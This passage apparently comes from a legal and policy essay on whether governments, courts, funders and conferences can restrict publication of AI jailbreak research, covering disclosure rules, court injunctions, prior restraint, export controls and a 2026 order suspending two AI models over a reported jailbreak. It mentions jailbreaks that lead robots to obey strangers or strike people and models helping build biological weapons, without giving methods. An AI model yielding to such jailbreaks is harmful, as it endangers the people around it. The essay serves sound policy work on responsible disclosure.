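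A government could ban early publication without collecting reports, or require reports and store them where its spies can't reach them. A ban on publishing before a repair would still suit AI badly, because a developer can silence a critic by never fixing the flaw. China's rule removes the pressure to fix flaws quickly that Project Zero's deadline creates. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that no developer can fully block might have to wait forever or ask the ministry for permission to publish.

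### Court orders

Courts can also stop a paper at a company's request, as the English High Court did with a computer science paper in *Volkswagen v. Garcia* (2013). Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham and two colleagues in the Netherlands had broken the Megamos Crypto chip, which keeps a car from starting unless it detects the right key. They notified the chip's manufacturer roughly nine months before they planned to present the work at a conference.

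Volkswagen argued that the paper would reveal a confidential algorithm. The researchers had extracted it from a program on sale online, and the judge thought somebody had probably obtained the algorithm improperly originally. He gave weight to academic freedom and the public's interest in learning about weak security. But he concluded that publication would help car thieves, and in June 2013 he barred the researchers from publishing the algorithm until a full trial. They withdrew the paper and published it in August 2015, after agreeing with Volkswagen to remove one sentence.

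The injunction probably improved safety less than one might expect from two years of secrecy. The weak chips were in cars and keys that Volkswagen couldn't repair with a software update, and a determined thief could buy the same program the researchers had bought. The paper would have saved that thief a lot of skilled work, though, so the judge's worry had some basis. An early negotiation over the one sentence might have protected drivers equally well without suppressing the rest of the paper.

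The Boston transit case of 2008 moved much faster. Three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned a talk at the DEF CON hacking conference about flaws in the city's subway tickets. The transit authority sued two days before the talk, and the next day a federal judge ordered the students not to give out information that would help anyone attack the system. They canceled the talk, but the organizers had already handed out the slides, and the authority had attached the students' confidential report to its public court filings.

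Ten days later another judge refused to extend the order. The authority had argued that the talk would violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the judge thought this was probably wrong because the relevant part of the Act covers sending harmful code to a computer, not speaking to an audience. The students then worked with the authority on its security, and could have done so without the lawsuit if the two sides had reached an understanding earlier.

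When a company asks a court to block publication of an attack, the judge has only a few hours to decide and must rely on the frightened company's account of the danger. The best argument for injunctions is that no other process is quick enough when a working attack is about to be published. If courts keep this power for AI attacks, they could at least appoint a neutral expert to run the attack before they decide, and let any emergency order expire after a few days.

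### Free speech and prior restraint

American courts are particularly suspicious of prior restraint, an official order that stops speech before it happens. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The government had to overcome a heavy presumption against such orders, and its claim that publication might harm national security was not enough.

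Courts have occasionally allowed restrictions on publishing technical information. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a small magazine, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after about six months because others had published similar information. The judge's reasoning would apply most naturally to weapons of mass destruction, and hardly at all to attacks on a robot dog. By suing, the government also revealed that the article was roughly right.

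The form in which research is published also matters. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that code is speech but allowed the restriction because it targeted what the program did. A general account of why robots obey strangers is therefore much safer legally to publish than a program that attacks robots. A jailbreak prompt is harder to classify because it is an ordinary sentence that also works like a program, and no American court appears to have decided whether to treat it as ordinary speech or as a program.

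Congress could also punish publication with criminal intent. A federal law already makes it a crime to distribute instructions for explosives or weapons of mass destruction while intending that someone use them in a violent federal crime. A similar law for AI attacks would not apply to ordinary researchers, but it would not cover careless ones either, and it would apply only after the attack was public.

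European law doesn't have the same presumption. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects expression but lets states restrict it by law if the restriction serves a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime, and is necessary in a democratic society. Article 10 permits prior restraints, but the European Court of Human Rights examines them with special care. In 1991 the court ruled that Britain had violated the Convention by keeping newspapers from reporting on *Spycatcher*, a former spy's memoir, after the book had come out in the United States.

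The *Spycatcher* reasoning matters for jailbreaks because they spread quickly. Once a method is on public forums, a European government would have trouble showing that silencing one researcher still protects anybody. Before then, a European court could more easily block publication, as the English judge did for Volkswagen. An American court would probably require much stronger evidence, and a researcher with colleagues in both places can publish from the more permissive one.

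### Export control

In the 1990s the United States treated encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it, and officials told him he needed an export license. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999 in *Bernstein v. United States*, holding that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint because officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and no real supervision by the courts.

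The ruling has less legal force than its fame suggests, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges, the government relaxed its rules in 2000, and the case never reached a final decision. The judges' objections are still a useful checklist for any rule that requires a license to publish AI attacks, and the Dutch license requirement for Fouchier's paper would have failed parts of it.

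Current American export rules mostly do not restrict published work. According to Harvard Law Review, their exception for widely disseminated software reflects free speech values. The Commerce Department's 2021 controls on hacking tools also exempt technical information shared to disclose a vulnerability to those who can fix it, so that a researcher in Ohio, for example, can warn a manufacturer in Germany without waiting for a license.

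In June 2026 the government used export control against a product because of a reported weakness in it. The formal reason, given in Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, was the risk that foreign military intelligence would use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter didn't mention cybersecurity, according to Gizmodo, but both sides publicly connected the order to Amazon's jailbreak report. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused.

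The order restricted access to the models but didn't prevent Amazon's researchers from publishing. The restriction affected users far more than censoring a paper would have, because everyone lost both models for over two weeks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objects that the same standard would halt nearly all new models, because every one has some narrow jailbreak.

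It isn't clear that the government had this power. The Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a license, and has often done so for computer chips, according to Just Security. But foreigners who use a model over the internet never receive the model itself, so Rozenshtein thinks export law may not cover such use. He notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access. He concludes that Congress should set standards and a procedure if the government wants to switch models on and off.

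Someone who finds a jailbreak now has to consider that reporting it to the US government could cause millions of people to lose access to the product. That gives competitors a reason to report it and friendly researchers a reason to keep quiet. Companies may also become less willing to let outsiders test their models. The government could reasonably reply that it can't ignore a dangerous weakness just because acting on it discourages reports, but this is convincing only if officials can distinguish dangerous weaknesses from trivial ones.

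Anthropic has proposed a scale for scoring jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The score would depend on how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it unlocks, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can obtain it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on added ability. The scale is sensible, but companies that sell models shouldn't be the only ones scoring jailbreaks.

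### Regulating how people handle findings

To reduce attacks, a government can regulate what makers, laboratories and authorities do with a finding instead of controlling who may speak. This raises fewer free speech problems and often deals with the danger more directly.

| Measure | Who has to comply | Penalty | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to receive and answer reports | Makers | Fines or loss of access to the market | Makers that don't sell in the country |
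| Secure storage | Companies, evaluators and authorities that hold unrepaired attacks | Fines, or loss of the right to hold them | Individuals who keep private notes |
| Funding conditions | Researchers with public grants, and their institutions | Loss of the grant and perhaps of future ones | Companies, hobbyists, scientists funded abroad |
| Journal and conference rules | Authors who want to publish there | Rejection | Anyone who posts the work elsewhere |

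A duty to answer reports has the best prospects, because much of the trouble in earlier cases began when a maker ignored a private warning. China's rule requires makers to keep a channel open for reports and save the records for at least six months, according to HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*. Britain has required makers of connected consumer products to publish a contact for security reports since April 2024. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will add a similar duty in December 2027. An inbox isn't enough, as the automated reply from SpaceXAI showed. A better rule would require a person to decide on each report within, say, two weeks, and cover jailbreaks as well as conventional flaws.

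Such a duty costs small companies money, particularly now that AI tools can produce thousands of reports, some of them wrong. The law could let a maker answer duplicate reports together and send doubtful ones to a coordinator. It could also protect researchers from being sued for good-faith mistakes. These burdens are modest compared with asking researchers to stay silent about a product whose maker ignores reports.

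Secure storage gets less attention than publication, though a thief can spread a method as widely as its author. An evaluator with hundreds of working jailbreaks should encrypt them, record who opens them and delete those it no longer needs. Governments should do the same. The United States has a process for deciding whether to disclose the vulnerabilities its agencies find or keep them for attacks, as Scott and colleagues explain. If researchers suspect that a reporting center supplies that process, fewer will report to it, so the law should bar a center for AI attacks from passing reported attacks to intelligence agencies for offensive use.

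Funding conditions are easy to enforce, since an agency can stop paying. They could require a researcher to plan for disclosure before starting, while the experiment is still easy to change. The bird flu board recommended the same thing in 2012, after arguing over papers that were already finished. American free speech law limits these conditions somewhat, because the government generally can't use a grant to control what the recipient says outside the funded project. The larger weakness is that a condition that governs nearly all dangerous virus research would reach only a fraction of the people who attack chatbots, because jailbreaking takes so little money.

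Conferences can set disclosure rules without government involvement. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) quotes the 2025 rules of two leading security conferences. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy considers 45 to 90 days' notice to the maker consistent with authors' ethical duties, and accepts longer delays only in exceptional cases. USENIX Security expects authors to tell the maker as soon as they discover a vulnerability, unless they have strong reasons not to. The IEEE rule discourages hasty publication and, unlike China's rule, also discourages endless secrecy.

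Academics take rejection seriously because their careers depend on publishing. Happe and Cito's doubts about ethics rules still apply, but a conference could address them by asking researchers for the date they notified the maker and for the maker's reply. A conference can't do much about an anonymous hacker who doesn't want to present there.

### When a restriction might be justified

None of these measures would stop a person who is about to post a reliable method for getting a popular open-weight model to help build a biological weapon. The maker can't patch copies that people have already downloaded, the possible victims can't protect themselves, and few readers need the exact wording. A legislature could defend a ban on publishing the exact method if it still let the researcher say that the weakness exists, how serious it is and which models have it.

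Officials who request the order should have to show a court that the method works and that it gives an attacker substantially more than public sources do. A panel with no stake in the model could test this in a few days. The order should expire unless the government proves its case again, because attackers may have found the method by then or newer models may have made it irrelevant. Expiry has a drawback for open-weight models, since old copies will still exist and may still be vulnerable. But under a permanent ban, nobody would have to check whether the method was still dangerous.

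The home robot that strikes people on command wouldn't meet this test. The harm is serious but local, the owner can unplug the robot or switch off its microphone, and the maker may be able to repair it. A regulator would do more good by making the company answer the researcher's email and warn its customers than by taking her to court.
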